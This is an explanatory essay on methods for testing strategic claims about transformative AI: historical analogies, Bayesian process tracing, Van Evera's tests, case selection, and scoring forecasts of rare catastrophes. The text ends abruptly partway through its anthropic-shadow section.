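# Testing strategic claims about transformative AI against history and current events

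## What strategic claims about transformative AI are and what testing them means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on the AI's effects, however the systems work and whoever owns them, so one very capable system or millions of modest ones could meet it. Some writers set a lower bar. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a University of Oxford research agenda, uses the term for AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. AI that upset the military balance and little else would meet this definition but might not meet the stricter one.

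A strategic claim describes how AI technology and actors, mostly AI developers and governments, will affect one another. It usually has the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow". For example, Carl Shulman argued in an early abstract that a lead in AI might translate into overwhelming military advantage, and that an arms race might therefore give states a reason to pursue even very dangerous research. Other familiar claims are that competition makes companies cut safety work and that a serious accident brings regulation. Many of these claims began as arguments from general principles because nobody had seen transformative AI.

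Strategic claims often appear alongside capability forecasts and policy proposals. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a date, not what people will do about it. A policy proposal recommends an action. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, contains all three. Kokotajlo's capability forecast is that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, is probably only a few years away. AI 2027, the scenario that made Kokotajlo's team known, also makes many strategic claims about how companies and governments will behave as superintelligence approaches. The team's newer *AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy proposal.

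The field has drawn this distinction since at least 2015, when Daniel Dewey's *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control* separated "technical foresight" from "strategy". Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, separated work that clarifies the problem from work that prescribes solutions. The distinction matters for testing because each kind of statement needs different evidence. A capability forecast can come true while every strategic claim attached to it fails. For example, transformative AI could arrive when predicted, but governments could respond in a way nobody expected. Forecasts still affect which strategies make sense. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* gives the example that slowly building up a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI is near. A proposal is not itself true or false, but it depends on claims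 that evidence can help test. "Governments should license large AI projects" assumes, among other things, that developers will not move to a country without licences.

### From general principles to history

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the best-known early treatment of AI strategy, and a large part of it proceeds from first principles. One chain of reasoning starts from a definition. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves equals the effort applied to improving it (Bostrom's term is optimization power, *O*) divided by the difficulty of improvement (recalcitrance, *R*):

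dI/dt = O / R

At first human engineers supply most of the effort. If the system later supplies all of it, so that *O* = *I*, and the difficulty stays at a constant *k*, then dI/dt = I/k. This gives exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/k), where *A* is the starting level. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and said that the real difficulty curve was unknown. But if such growth took a project from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a second project would be unlikely to be at the same stage at the same time. The first might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

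Nothing in that chain comes from the historical record, but Bostrom used history to estimate one missing quantity, the gap between a leading project and its nearest follower. China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, but such gaps have narrowed as knowledge has spread faster, and Bostrom judged that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. The conclusion therefore depends on comparing a takeoff duration derived from theory with a gap estimated from past cases. A six-month lead is decisive if the takeoff lasts three weeks, but may be worth little if it lasts twenty years. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were "probably wrong".

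Attempts to use history more systematically had begun a little earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across the board. The summary, MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), lists six features that would make a past case informative:

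- the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time
- the world has very little experience with it
- a good outcome may need difficult global coordination
- preparation may need a lot of careful work in advance
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem
- the stakes are global

Climate change was a poor match for AGI on incentives, because its harms fall mostly on poor people in poor countries. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small. Even the highest estimate of expected losses, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. The financial crisis matched well enough to give "some small reason" for concern about how policy-makers would cope with AGI. The evidence was thin, since Sinick's account of the crisis relied on a single book, and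 MIRI drew no confident conclusion. But MIRI had committed in advance to publishing the whole correspondence, so it could not quietly drop an unwelcome result. In a companion project, *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick looked for historical examples that would support an objection to MIRI's mission, that people can rarely steer distant events through targeted action today.

Luke Muehlhauser, who directed MIRI and commissioned this work, also drew up lists of open questions. An early one was *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and a later one, from 2014, set out questions for the study of superintelligence strategy. Others soon used the 2014 list. *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, took its research suggestions "almost entirely" from it. *List of multipolar research projects*, which the research group AI Impacts produced from a workshop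 in January 2015, also pointed readers to it. ("Multipolar" describes a future in which many AI projects matter and none dominates.) One project on the AI Impacts list was to collect data on how far ahead the leading team tends to be in ordinary software development and how often the lead changes hands. This made Bostrom's question about gaps something a research assistant could measure.

By 2018, history was an established part of the research programme. Dafoe called it plausible and important that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller, and asked whether this conclusion was robust. In his agenda, he pointed researchers to the nuclear arms race, patent races, industrialisation, electrification and computerisation, and asked how each fails as an analogy.

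Much historical work followed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Much of this literature does not test anything. Hatz found scholars using nuclear history to supply concepts such as deterrence, to give warnings, and to make radical proposals respectable. These uses are legitimate, and Hatz defends them, partly because they work even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. But borrowing the concept of deterrence from the Cold War does not show whether deterrence will work between AI powers.

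### Four kinds of claim

What would count as a test depends on what sort of thing the claim asserts.

Some claims are only about what is possible, for example that one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody catches up. A single clear case is enough to establish that something is possible, while failing to find one is only weak evidence against it. China's silk monopoly shows that long technological leads are possible in general. It is at most suggestive for AI, because keeping silkworms inside a border is a different problem from keeping software inside a company, and it doesn't show how likely such a lead would be. Theory can also help by showing that nothing known rules out the outcome.

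Testing a claim about how often something happens requires counting cases. One such claim is that work begun decades ahead of a danger, as some AI safety research was, rarely succeeds. Testing it requires a base rate, which is the share of cases in some set, called the reference class, in which the outcome occurred. If a historian lists 40 early efforts against distant dangers and 10 of them worked, the base rate is 25%. If 8 of those 40 dealt with a technology that did not yet exist, and only 1 of the 8 worked, the base rate in this narrower reference class is 12.5%. AI safety belongs to both classes, and we cannot decide which one to use by arithmetic.

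Real counts are harder to find. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), researchers spent 10 to 20 hours on 20 leads. They looked for specific efforts to address severe and complex problems, made decades ahead and without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on success. They found no clear examples, though six might qualify on further study. None of the leads was clearly as prescient as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to head off nuclear danger. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts, since three successes could come from four attempts or from a hundred. In its notes on early action, AI Impacts says successes may be few because such efforts usually fail or because hardly anyone makes them.

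Other claims are causal, such as Dafoe's proposition that a narrow lead makes a race more dangerous. Counting cases is not enough to test this, since close races might also be the ones with the most at stake, and the high stakes might be what makes them dangerous. The best evidence comes from comparing close races with lopsided ones that are otherwise alike, or from following a single race from the inside to see whether decision-makers took risks *because* a rival was close. In the second approach, called process tracing, the researcher works out what evidence each step of the supposed cause would leave in minutes, letters or budgets, and then looks for it. Formal models can clarify the logic but cannot settle whether the claim is true, and here their results conflict. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, while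 Dafoe cites one by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the racers are far apart. Historical evidence is also limited, as several of the scholars in Hatz's review acknowledge, because nobody can rerun the 1940s without the Soviet Union to see what the United States would have done.

Finally, a claim may lay out a sequence of future events. AI 2027 is the best-known example. Readers can test such a claim step by step, by checking whether each event happens on time, late, in a different order or not at all. It is easy to overestimate the probability of the whole sequence because each step sounds plausible given the one before. If there are five steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

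Published arguments often combine several of these. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument that great powers will use cyberattacks or even missiles to stop a rival from building superintelligence. It begins by restating the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions. This lets a critic challenge one part at a time, though it doesn't change how likely the argument is to be true.

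### Fitting the past, surviving events and scoring forecasts

A claim of any kind can be tested against evidence in different ways. It may fit cases already known when someone made it, or it may remain consistent with later events. Its author may also have derived dated forecasts from it, which others can score.

In any of these tests, a likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion of the claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, so evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion. For example, suppose the claim is that competition makes developers cut safety, and the evidence is that a company shortens its safety testing within a month of a rival's launch. If this has a 60% chance of happening when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false (companies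 also shorten tests for other reasons), the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Agreement with past cases often has a ratio close to 1, because the cases inspired the claim. If a writer reads about the nuclear arms race and concludes that rivals always neglect safety, the claim was certain to fit the nuclear arms race, whether or not it holds elsewhere. Adding more cases doesn't solve the problem if the writer had many ideas to choose from. Suppose twenty generalisations are all false, and each has an even chance of matching any given case by luck. The chance that a particular one matches five cases out of five is 1/32, or about 3%. If the generalisations are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 47%, and that is the one the writer publishes. Its chance of matching five new cases is still about 3%.

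Old cases can still establish that something is possible, and a case the author did not know about tests a claim as well as a new one does. Choosing cases by written criteria, as MIRI did, also helps because it leaves less room to pick cases that support the claim. But a researcher who wants to test a claim against history should first find out which cases it was based on.

Testing claims against later events avoids the problem, since nobody can tailor a claim to something that has not happened yet. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that researchers did basic AI work in the open, and that this might change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a strategic military or economic asset. Anyone can compare that with what AI laboratories have published since. The *AI futurism reading list*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compiled for a strategy fellowship, advises readers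 to ask routinely how each text's predictions have fared in light of recent evidence.

Vague claims can pass this test almost regardless of what happens. "Governments will take a growing interest in AI" would have been true under nearly any course of events after 2018, so passing the test gives it a likelihood ratio barely above 1. The result also depends on who is judging, because a sympathetic reader years later will tend to remember the passages that came true and read the others generously.

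Dated forecasts remove most of that freedom. The forecaster states an event, a deadline and a probability, and says beforehand what will count as the event happening. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

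Scoring works best on questions that resolve soon and could go either way. Dafoe warned that if every forecast in a set has a probability below 1%, researchers will learn little from seeing none of the events occur. Few strategic claims are specific enough to score. For example, "Competition makes developers cut safety" lacks a deadline, a threshold for how much cutting would count, and a definition of which developers it covers.

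## Turning a strategic claim into predictions that evidence can contradict

Almost any company history could fit the claim that "a developer that fears losing its lead shortens its safety tests." If a company cuts its tests, a supporter of the claim can point to some rival, and if it doesn't, the supporter can reply that the company was never really afraid. Before looking at the evidence, a researcher has to state the claim in enough detail to rule out that reply. Political scientists face the same problem when they study wars and revolutions, where they can seldom run experiments. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) sets out much of the standard procedure for dealing with it.

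### Writing the claim out in full

The claim attributes fear to "a developer", which is a company, so the researcher first identifies which people in the company it is about. Suppose it means the senior executives who set release dates. A claim about engineers who skip tests without telling anyone would need different evidence.

The next step is to state the scope conditions, the circumstances that must hold for the claim to apply. Van Evera's example is that sunshine makes grass grow, but only if it also rains. Here, the company must have a lead to lose, and its executives must be free to decide how long testing lasts, without a law or contract fixing it. Testing must also be what delays the release, because cutting tests that finish weeks before everything else is ready gains no time.

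Adding conditions later is an easy way to rescue a failed claim. Suppose an anxious company runs its tests in full, and a supporter then says the claim only ever covered companies with impatient investors. Van Evera allows this kind of repair, since the narrower claim may well be true. But TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British education research body, advises that the bigger the change, the more important it is to derive and test new predictions.

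The researcher then writes out each causal step. Van Evera holds that a theory nobody can draw as a chain of arrows is not yet a theory. This one might look like this:

fear of losing the lead → earlier release date → too little time for the planned tests → shorter tests

Three arrows give six testable claims: one for each arrow, two that skip a step, and the overall claim that links fear to shorter tests. The last arrow looks the weakest, because a company that runs short of time could hire more testers or move the date back again.

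Each step should leave something in the record:

- **Fear:** board papers or messages in which executives discuss a rival's progress
- **Earlier release date:** successive versions of the release schedule
- **Too little time:** a testing plan that needs more days than the new schedule allows
- **Shorter tests:** a gap between the testing plan and the tests the company actually ran

A proposed cause must also come before its effect. If the executives moved the release date in March and first heard about the rival's model in April, fear of that model did not cause the change. Predictions must describe something observable as well. "Companies with a rival less than three months behind them test for fewer days than companies with longer leads" could turn out to be false, while "we should see fear causing shorter tests" only repeats the claim.

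Finding the middle steps gives a claim only limited support. Executives may move a release date for many reasons, so an earlier date is weak evidence that they acted out of fear. *The Use of Clues*, a set of slides by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, argues formally that finding an intermediate step has quite limited value as evidence, especially in long chains, but that evidence of its absence can be powerful.

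How much a missing document counts against a claim depends on how likely the document would be to exist if the claim were true. Van Evera describes a dispute over the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to start the war so that they could seize the Philippines, but nobody has found any mention of the plot in the leaders' diaries, private letters or official archives. Critics think a real plot would have left some mention there, while believers answer that good conspirators leave no records. Anyone studying an AI company will face the same difficulty, because executives who expect lawsuits may avoid writing down that they cut tests to beat a rival. Researchers should therefore decide how likely such a document would be, if the claim were true, before they search for it.

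The researcher also needs a specific rival explanation, because "the claim is false" is too vague. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, illustrate this with a murder case in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken it to frame A. Similarly, a company might cut its tests because new software runs them faster, because earlier models caused no trouble, or because it is short of money, and each of these explanations would leave different evidence.

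Evidence that fits a claim can count against it if it fits the rival explanation better. Suppose the company's files show that it ran every planned test in half the planned time. Fear could explain this, since frightened executives might have told everyone to hurry. But if this result has a probability of 0.3 under fear and 0.8 under faster software, someone who gave the fear explanation a 50% chance should lower that to about 27%.

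The last step is to decide in advance what evidence would count against the claim. "Shorter" needs a threshold, such as the company dropping a planned test or running at least a fifth fewer days of testing than it had planned. The researcher might also write, "If the executives cut the tests before they knew about the rival, I will reject fear of that rival as the explanation."

Methodologists disagree about how much this advance commitment matters. Van Evera lists the ban on testing a theory with the evidence that inspired it among the "methodology myths", because researchers nearly always know something about their data beforehand. Fairfield and Charman (2018) argue in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* that counting a fact as both background knowledge and evidence doesn't change the answer if the reasoning is correct, because "X and X" is just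 X. They are right that the strength of a piece of evidence does not depend on when somebody wrote the prediction down. But someone who has already read an incriminating message will struggle to judge how likely it was under the rival explanation, and someone who has publicly taken a side on AI will struggle more. Writing the prediction down first takes little effort and helps guard against this bias.

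### Van Evera's four tests

Van Evera calls a prediction certain if the evidence must appear when the claim is true, and unique if nothing else would plausibly produce that evidence. A prediction can have both qualities, either one, or neither, which gives four kinds of test.

A **hoop test** is certain but not unique. If the accused was not in the state on the day of the murder, the accused is innocent, but being in the state proves very little. A **smoking-gun test** is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost surely guilty, but not having one doesn't prove innocence. A **doubly decisive test** is both certain and unique, like a bank camera that films the robbers' faces. A **straw-in-the-wind test** is neither certain nor unique. If Hitler ordered the Holocaust, we would probably expect to find a written order. There is none, yet historians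 agree that he gave the order. Van Evera admits that most of the predictions political scientists work with are of this weak kind.

Likelihood ratios can express all four tests as numbers. If a search has probability *p* of finding the evidence when the claim is true and *q* when it is false, the ratio is *p*/*q* if the search finds the evidence and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not.

Suppose a company cut its testing from six weeks to three before a launch. For simplicity, assume that either the executives feared losing their lead or new software made the tests faster, but not both.

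| Test | Evidence | Probability if fear explains the cut | Probability if software does | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The executives knew of a rival's coming launch before they cut the tests | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | In a message, an executive orders the cut so as to launch before the rival | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Straw in the wind | A member of the testing team resigns within a year | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
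| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes of the meeting that cut the tests give the rival's launch as the reason | 0.95 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.05 |

The hoop test gets 0.95 rather than 1 because the files may be incomplete. It gets 0.5 under the software explanation because executives often hear about rivals' launches anyway.

A researcher updates by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. If she starts at 50%, her odds are 1 to 1. If the executives knew about the rival, the odds become 1.9 to 1, a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 66%. If they did not know, the odds fall to 0.1 to 1, or about 9%.

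Suppose the explanation passes the hoop test and the researcher then searches the messages. Finding the order to beat the rival multiplies the odds by 10, giving 19 to 1, or about 95%. Finding no such order multiplies them by 0.72, giving 1.37 to 1, or about 58%. So a successful search raises the explanation's probability by 29 percentage points, while a failed one lowers it by 8.

After failing a hoop test, the claim here still had a 9% chance of being true, although Van Evera wrote that such a failure "kills" a theory. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdrew his earlier description of passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient to confirm it. No test can take the probability all the way to 0% or 100%, because some evidence is always out of reach and researchers can misread what they have.

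How much a test changes someone's confidence also depends on how confident they were before it. Someone who was 99% sure that fear explains the cut, perhaps after many similar cases, would still be about 91% sure after the same failed hoop test. Humphreys and Jacobs, who have worked out this mathematics in detail, point out that surprising evidence against a well-supported claim is often a false alarm, even though it intuitively seems especially informative.

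### Bayesian process tracing

This calculation makes process tracing an application of Bayes' rule. Fairfield and Charman take it further than Van Evera did and drop the four test types, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. In their version, the researcher lists the competing explanations, gives each a starting probability, and then asks for each one how surprising the evidence would be if that explanation were true.

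Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, as engineers measure sound. The formula is 10 × log₁₀ of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Decibels from successive pieces of evidence can be added, which is easier than multiplying likelihood ratios. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive. The executive's message, at 10 decibels, falls well short of that. So does Bennett's example of a smoking-gun test, where probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 give about 6 decibels.

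Their worked example comes from Fairfield's research on Chile, where the right-wing opposition agreed in 2005 to abolish a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield argued that the opposition agreed because the president had publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign and it feared punishment from voters. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had discussed abolishing the subsidy during several earlier reforms but gave up each time because the right resisted.

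One competing explanation was that Chile's party institutions encourage consensus. Fairfield and Charman judged that the officials' account favoured Fairfield's explanation over this one by 30 decibels, because the institutions had been the same during the earlier failures. Another explanation was that the opposition's wealthy supporters had fewer assets left that qualified for the subsidy. Fairfield and Charman judged that the same account favoured Fairfield's explanation over this one by only 3 decibels. A researcher who compared Fairfield's explanation with "some other cause" would have missed this difference.

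All of this takes a lot of work. Fairfield and Charman's analysis of the Chilean case covered only six pieces of evidence but was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

*Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs 2015) develops a version that combines clues from inside cases with patterns across many cases. A study of AI developers could combine internal documents from two or three companies with data on how long testing lasted before every major launch. The evidence can also change how much weight the researcher gives the clues. For instance, if incriminating messages keep turning up at companies that had no close rival, such messages are weaker evidence than the researcher thought.

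### Are the numbers worth anything?

An obvious objection is that the probabilities are made up. Nobody has examined a hundred companies that automated their tests and counted how many had an incriminating message in their files. If the 0.03 in the invented case should be 0.1, finding the message gives a probability of 85% instead of 95%. If it should be 0.2, the probability is 74%.

Fairfield and Charman concede that the social sciences have no clear procedure for turning complex qualitative evidence into precise probabilities, and that using numbers may only hide the vagueness. Zaks (2020) goes further in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluding that Bayesian process tracing as it stands introduces more bias than it corrects.

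Its defenders have several replies. Bennett argues that researchers already make these assumptions whenever they call a document "strong evidence", and that writing down numbers makes the assumptions visible. Fairfield and Charman suggest either leaving the starting probability to the reader and reporting only the likelihood ratios, or repeating the calculation with different figures. When they repeated it for Chile, they found that a sceptic would need either an extremely strong prior belief against Fairfield's explanation or a much lower opinion of the evidence to remain unconvinced. Humphreys and Jacobs propose deriving the value of each clue from an explicit causal model, so that critics can challenge the model as well as the number. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield reply directly to Zaks and are much more positive about what the method can do.

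The defenders are right that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. But Fairfield and Charman also accept that when evidence conflicts, small changes to the probabilities can reverse the conclusion. Evidence about AI strategy often conflicts, so a final figure of 95% deserves little trust. The individual ratios are more useful, because two people who disagree about a company can use them to find out whether they disagree about the message, the timing or the starting odds.

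A second objection is that pieces of evidence often depend on one another, so multiplying their ratios counts the same information twice. In the invented case, nobody could write "cut the tests so that we launch before them" without knowing about the rival's launch, so the 0.3 and 0.03 in the table have to be probabilities *given that the executives knew*. If the researcher had found the message first, its probability would have been 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 under fear and 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 under software, a ratio of 19. Learning afterwards that the executives knew about the launch would have added nothing, so the odds end at 19 to 1 in either order. A researcher who multiplied 19 by another 1.9 would wrongly reach 36 to 1.

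The error grows quickly with more sources. Suppose a former employee tells a newspaper about the message, and two other outlets repeat the story. Treating the three reports as independent, with a ratio of 5 each, gives a combined ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the second and third reports only copy the first, the combined ratio should be 5.

Fairfield and Charman recommend judging each new piece of evidence given everything already included, and treating similar statements from similar sources as one piece. They also record testimony as "this person said X" rather than as X, because a former employee with a grievance might say panic over a rival caused the cut even if software caused it. These rules are correct, but they admit that applying them to a large body of qualitative evidence can be extremely hard.

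### Most-likely and least-likely cases

Explaining why one company cut its tests does not establish that fear generally leads companies to cut tests. How well a study tests the general claim depends on which companies the researcher examines. In a 1975 essay, the political scientist Harry Eckstein called a case that provides a strong test a "crucial case". The best-known kinds are most-likely and least-likely cases.

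In a most-likely case everything favours the claim, so failure is damaging, as it is in a hoop test. An example is a small company that depends on one leading model, with a rival days from launch and no outside rules on testing. If fear tends to shorten tests, the chance that this company cuts them might be 0.95. If fear has no such effect, the chance might still be 0.6, because small companies cut tests for other reasons. A cut therefore raises the probability of the general claim only from 50% to about 61%, but full-length tests lower it to about 11%.

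In a least-likely case, the circumstances work against the claim, so the claim gains strong support if it holds anyway. An example would be a company whose independent safety board can delay any launch and whose founders have staked their reputations on caution. The chance that this company cuts its tests under pressure from a rival might be 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. If the company does cut them, the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to about 93%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 43%. Like a smoking-gun test, this case can strongly support the claim but only slightly weaken it.

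Van Evera warns that a least-likely case can be unfair. A true claim may fail because strong opposing forces hide the predicted effect. And if the case is least likely because a scope condition is missing, a failure doesn't test the claim where it does apply. For example, a company that must by law test for six weeks will do so however frightened its executives are. Researchers who label a case after seeing how it turned out can also call every success a least-likely case and every failure an unfair one, so the label and the reasons for it belong in the written plan.

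### Choosing cases by their outcome

The natural way to study why companies shorten safety tests is to collect cases where they did. Suppose a researcher finds 20 such launches, and in 18 of them the developer feared a close rival. That 90% looks like strong support for the claim.

Suppose there were 100 launches, and that in 72 of the 80 with full-length tests the developer also feared a close rival. Developers then cut their tests in 18 of the 90 launches where they feared a rival and in 2 of the other 10. Both rates are 20%, so fear made no visible difference. But if developers had feared a rival in only 32 of those 80 launches, the rates would be 18 out of 50 and 2 out of 50, or 36% against 4%. The 20 launches the researcher studied are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which one is true.

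For this reason the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba told researchers to avoid any design in which every case has the same outcome. Van Evera thinks this is too strict and allows three exceptions. Researchers may already know what normal conditions look like and can compare their cases with those. A single case may contain enough variation, as when a company's lead shrinks and grows several times over five years. Or the records may be detailed enough for process tracing, which doesn't need a comparison with other companies.

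The exception for known normal conditions is easy to misuse. The political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised some scholars for choosing cases by outcome. Van Evera argues that they went wrong because they misjudged what was normal, such as how intensely governments around the world usually repressed labour. A researcher who assumes that close rivals are unusual in AI could make the same mistake.

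Evidence about AI companies is partly selected before researchers collect it. Journalists can report a former employee's account of executives cancelling a test, but they have little to report when a company runs every test and a rival overtakes it. Historical analogies have the same bias, since people remember the races that ended badly. A safer method is to list every major launch in a period using only release dates, and then look up how long each developer tested and how close its nearest rival was.

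## Why predictions of rare catastrophes are hard to check

Developers launch AI models often enough for a researcher to compare dozens of launches. Researchers have no similar set of cases for testing the claim that an AI arms race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe every year. Even if the claim is true, most years will pass without a catastrophe, as they would if the risk were 1%.

### What quiet years can show

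If the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1%, the chance of a year without one is 99%, and if the risk is 5%, the chance is 95%. One year without a catastrophe therefore favours the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the risk stays constant and the years are independent, the ratio after *n* such years is (0.99/0.95)ⁿ.

| Quiet years | Ratio favouring 1% over 5% | Ratio favouring 0.1% over 1% |
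|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 56 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 62 | 2.5 |

Someone who starts out thinking that annual catastrophe risks of 1% and 5% are equally likely would still give 5% a 22% chance after 30 quiet years, meaning years without a catastrophe. Fairfield and Charman treat 30 decibels of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, as decisive, and reaching it would take about 168 quiet years. Distinguishing 0.1% from 1% is slower still, and even a ratio of 10 would take about 254 quiet years. That difference matters because over a century an annual risk of 1% adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe, and one of 0.1% to about 10%. A single catastrophe would favour 5% over 1% by a ratio of 5, enough to cancel 39 quiet years.

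By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*. An event with probability *p* in each trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not happening in *n* trials. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied the exact formula to the risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. From the 37 years without such a war between 1975 and 2012, they calculated an upper bound of 8% a year. They accepted that many readers would find even 8% too high for the test to be very useful. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 years without such a war.

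The bound means that if the yearly risk were higher than 8%, 37 quiet years in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 8%. The bound assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the danger from AI grows as the systems become more capable, quiet years with weak systems are poor evidence about the danger from strong ones.

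### Scoring very small probabilities

Brier scores barely distinguish accurate from inaccurate forecasts of rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten does slightly better. If it does happen, they score 0.980 and 0.998. Weighting these by the true probabilities gives expected scores of 0.009900 and 0.009981, a gap of 0.000081. That is about a thousandth of 0.086, the average Brier score that Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments.

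With 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the worse forecaster gets the better score. The expected gap between the forecasters' scores would reach twice its standard error only with about 2,000 questions. A logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. It penalizes near-zero forecasts more heavily when the event happens, but would still require about 1,100 questions. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found that conclusions about forecasters of world events vary greatly with the scoring rule, so anyone comparing forecasters should pick a rule before seeing the results.

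Low-probability questions can make forecasters look better than they are. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) explains that it is easier to predict that a plane won't crash than to predict whether it will arrive late. A forecaster with an excellent average score may have answered many questions as easy as the one about crashes.

### Warnings, distant outcomes and missing judges

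A correct warning may look like a false alarm if it leads people to remove the danger. On 9 November 1979, the American missile warning system reported a Soviet attack because someone had left an exercise tape in it. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House report, recounts that in 1980 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) changed its rules on the evidence needed to support a launch on warning. If an analyst had predicted in 1979 that false alarms would cause a war within twenty years, the peace that followed would not show how dangerous the old rules were, because the rules had changed.

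Suppose that a danger, if real, has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe when governments ignore it and a 5% chance when they act. If it isn't real, no catastrophe will happen. Someone who initially gives the danger a 50% chance of being real should lower that estimate to 33% if governments ignore the warning and nothing happens. If governments act and nothing happens, the estimate should fall only to 49% (assuming they were equally likely to act whether or not the danger was real), so the lack of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether the warning was right.

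A forecaster can try to get round this by saying what will happen "if governments do nothing", but nobody can score that forecast if governments act. Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that a forecaster who believes masks save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the American government required masks than if it did not, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, forecasters might think catastrophe more likely if governments license AI developers, because they expect licensing to follow frightening accidents.

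Many forecasts about AI concern outcomes decades away. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 will get no feedback for most of a career, and even when that forecast resolves, it will be only weak evidence of the forecaster's judgement. Forecasters might be judged on their short-term accuracy instead, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear link between that accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

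Extinction forecasts also remove the usual incentive to be honest, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Forecasters normally get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. But if they are scored only when humanity survives, a forecast of *q* always scores *q*². Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% would do best to report 0%.

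### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers argue that our survival also distorts the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give the example of a supervolcano. Suppose it had a probability *P* of erupting during some past period, and humanity had a probability *Q* of surviving an eruption. Anyone who looks back at that period must belong to a humanity that survived it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eruption happened, given that we are here, is

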